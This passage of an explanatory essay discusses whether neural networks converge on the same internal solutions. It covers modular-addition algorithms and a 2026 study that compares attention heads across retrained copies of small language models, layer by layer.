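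Networks that received the two numbers side by side, rather than added together, kept the two angles separate and responded about equally however far apart the numbers were. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count both designs as one class, since adding the arrows is a simplified version of keeping both. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes a single abstract algorithm behind solutions that look different unit by unit. Damage should still affect the two designs differently. If only one assignment of angles survived, a network that adds arrows should struggle with numbers half a clock apart, while one that keeps the angles separate should not.

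Convergence evidently doesn't require natural images or sounds. It doesn't require local computation either, since the answer in modular addition depends on both numbers in full. Modular addition shares strict symmetry with motion detection. Mirror symmetry removed most of the freedom from the ten-weight motion detector, and the regularity of the clock plays a similar part in modular addition. Recognising a cup or understanding a sentence has no comparably strict rule.

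### Retraining a language model

Language models offer a test on a less tidy task. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 designs of small language model, most of them 50 times, changing only the random starting weights between copies of a design. They examined attention heads, the parts of each layer that determine how much each word draws on earlier ones. They matched each head in one copy to the most similar head in the same layer of another copy, scoring similarity on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

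In an eight-layer model, the average similarity score was close to 1 in the first layer, fell to about 0.70 in the fifth and rose again towards the end. Even 0.70 may overstate the resemblance in the middle layers. Attention weights are never negative, so unrelated heads also score above zero, and picking the best of several candidates raises the score further.

The first layer again converged best, even though these networks receive no sensory input. The recovery near the end suggests that agreement doesn't simply fade with depth. It may be strongest close to what the networks share, here the input text and the words they must predict. But vision networks with the same categories failed to recognise one another's final-stage metamers. Bali and colleagues compared heads on ordinary text, and networks can respond similarly to ordinary inputs while responding differently to artificial ones.

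The running total to which all the heads add their results varied less between copies than the heads did, so the models carried similar information even where their heads computed it differently. *What, Where, and How* (2026) reports a comparable result for two models of computer code. Both had dedicated circuits for the same concepts, but the circuits were in different layers and built up differently. The comparison covers only two models, so the result could be peculiar to them. A broader review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), also finds more support for weak universality than for strong.

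Bali and colleagues made the heads of deeper models more consistent by changing how training pulls the weights towards zero. This change hardly affected how well the models predicted text. The task was the same in both cases, so it can't have determined how far the circuits converged.
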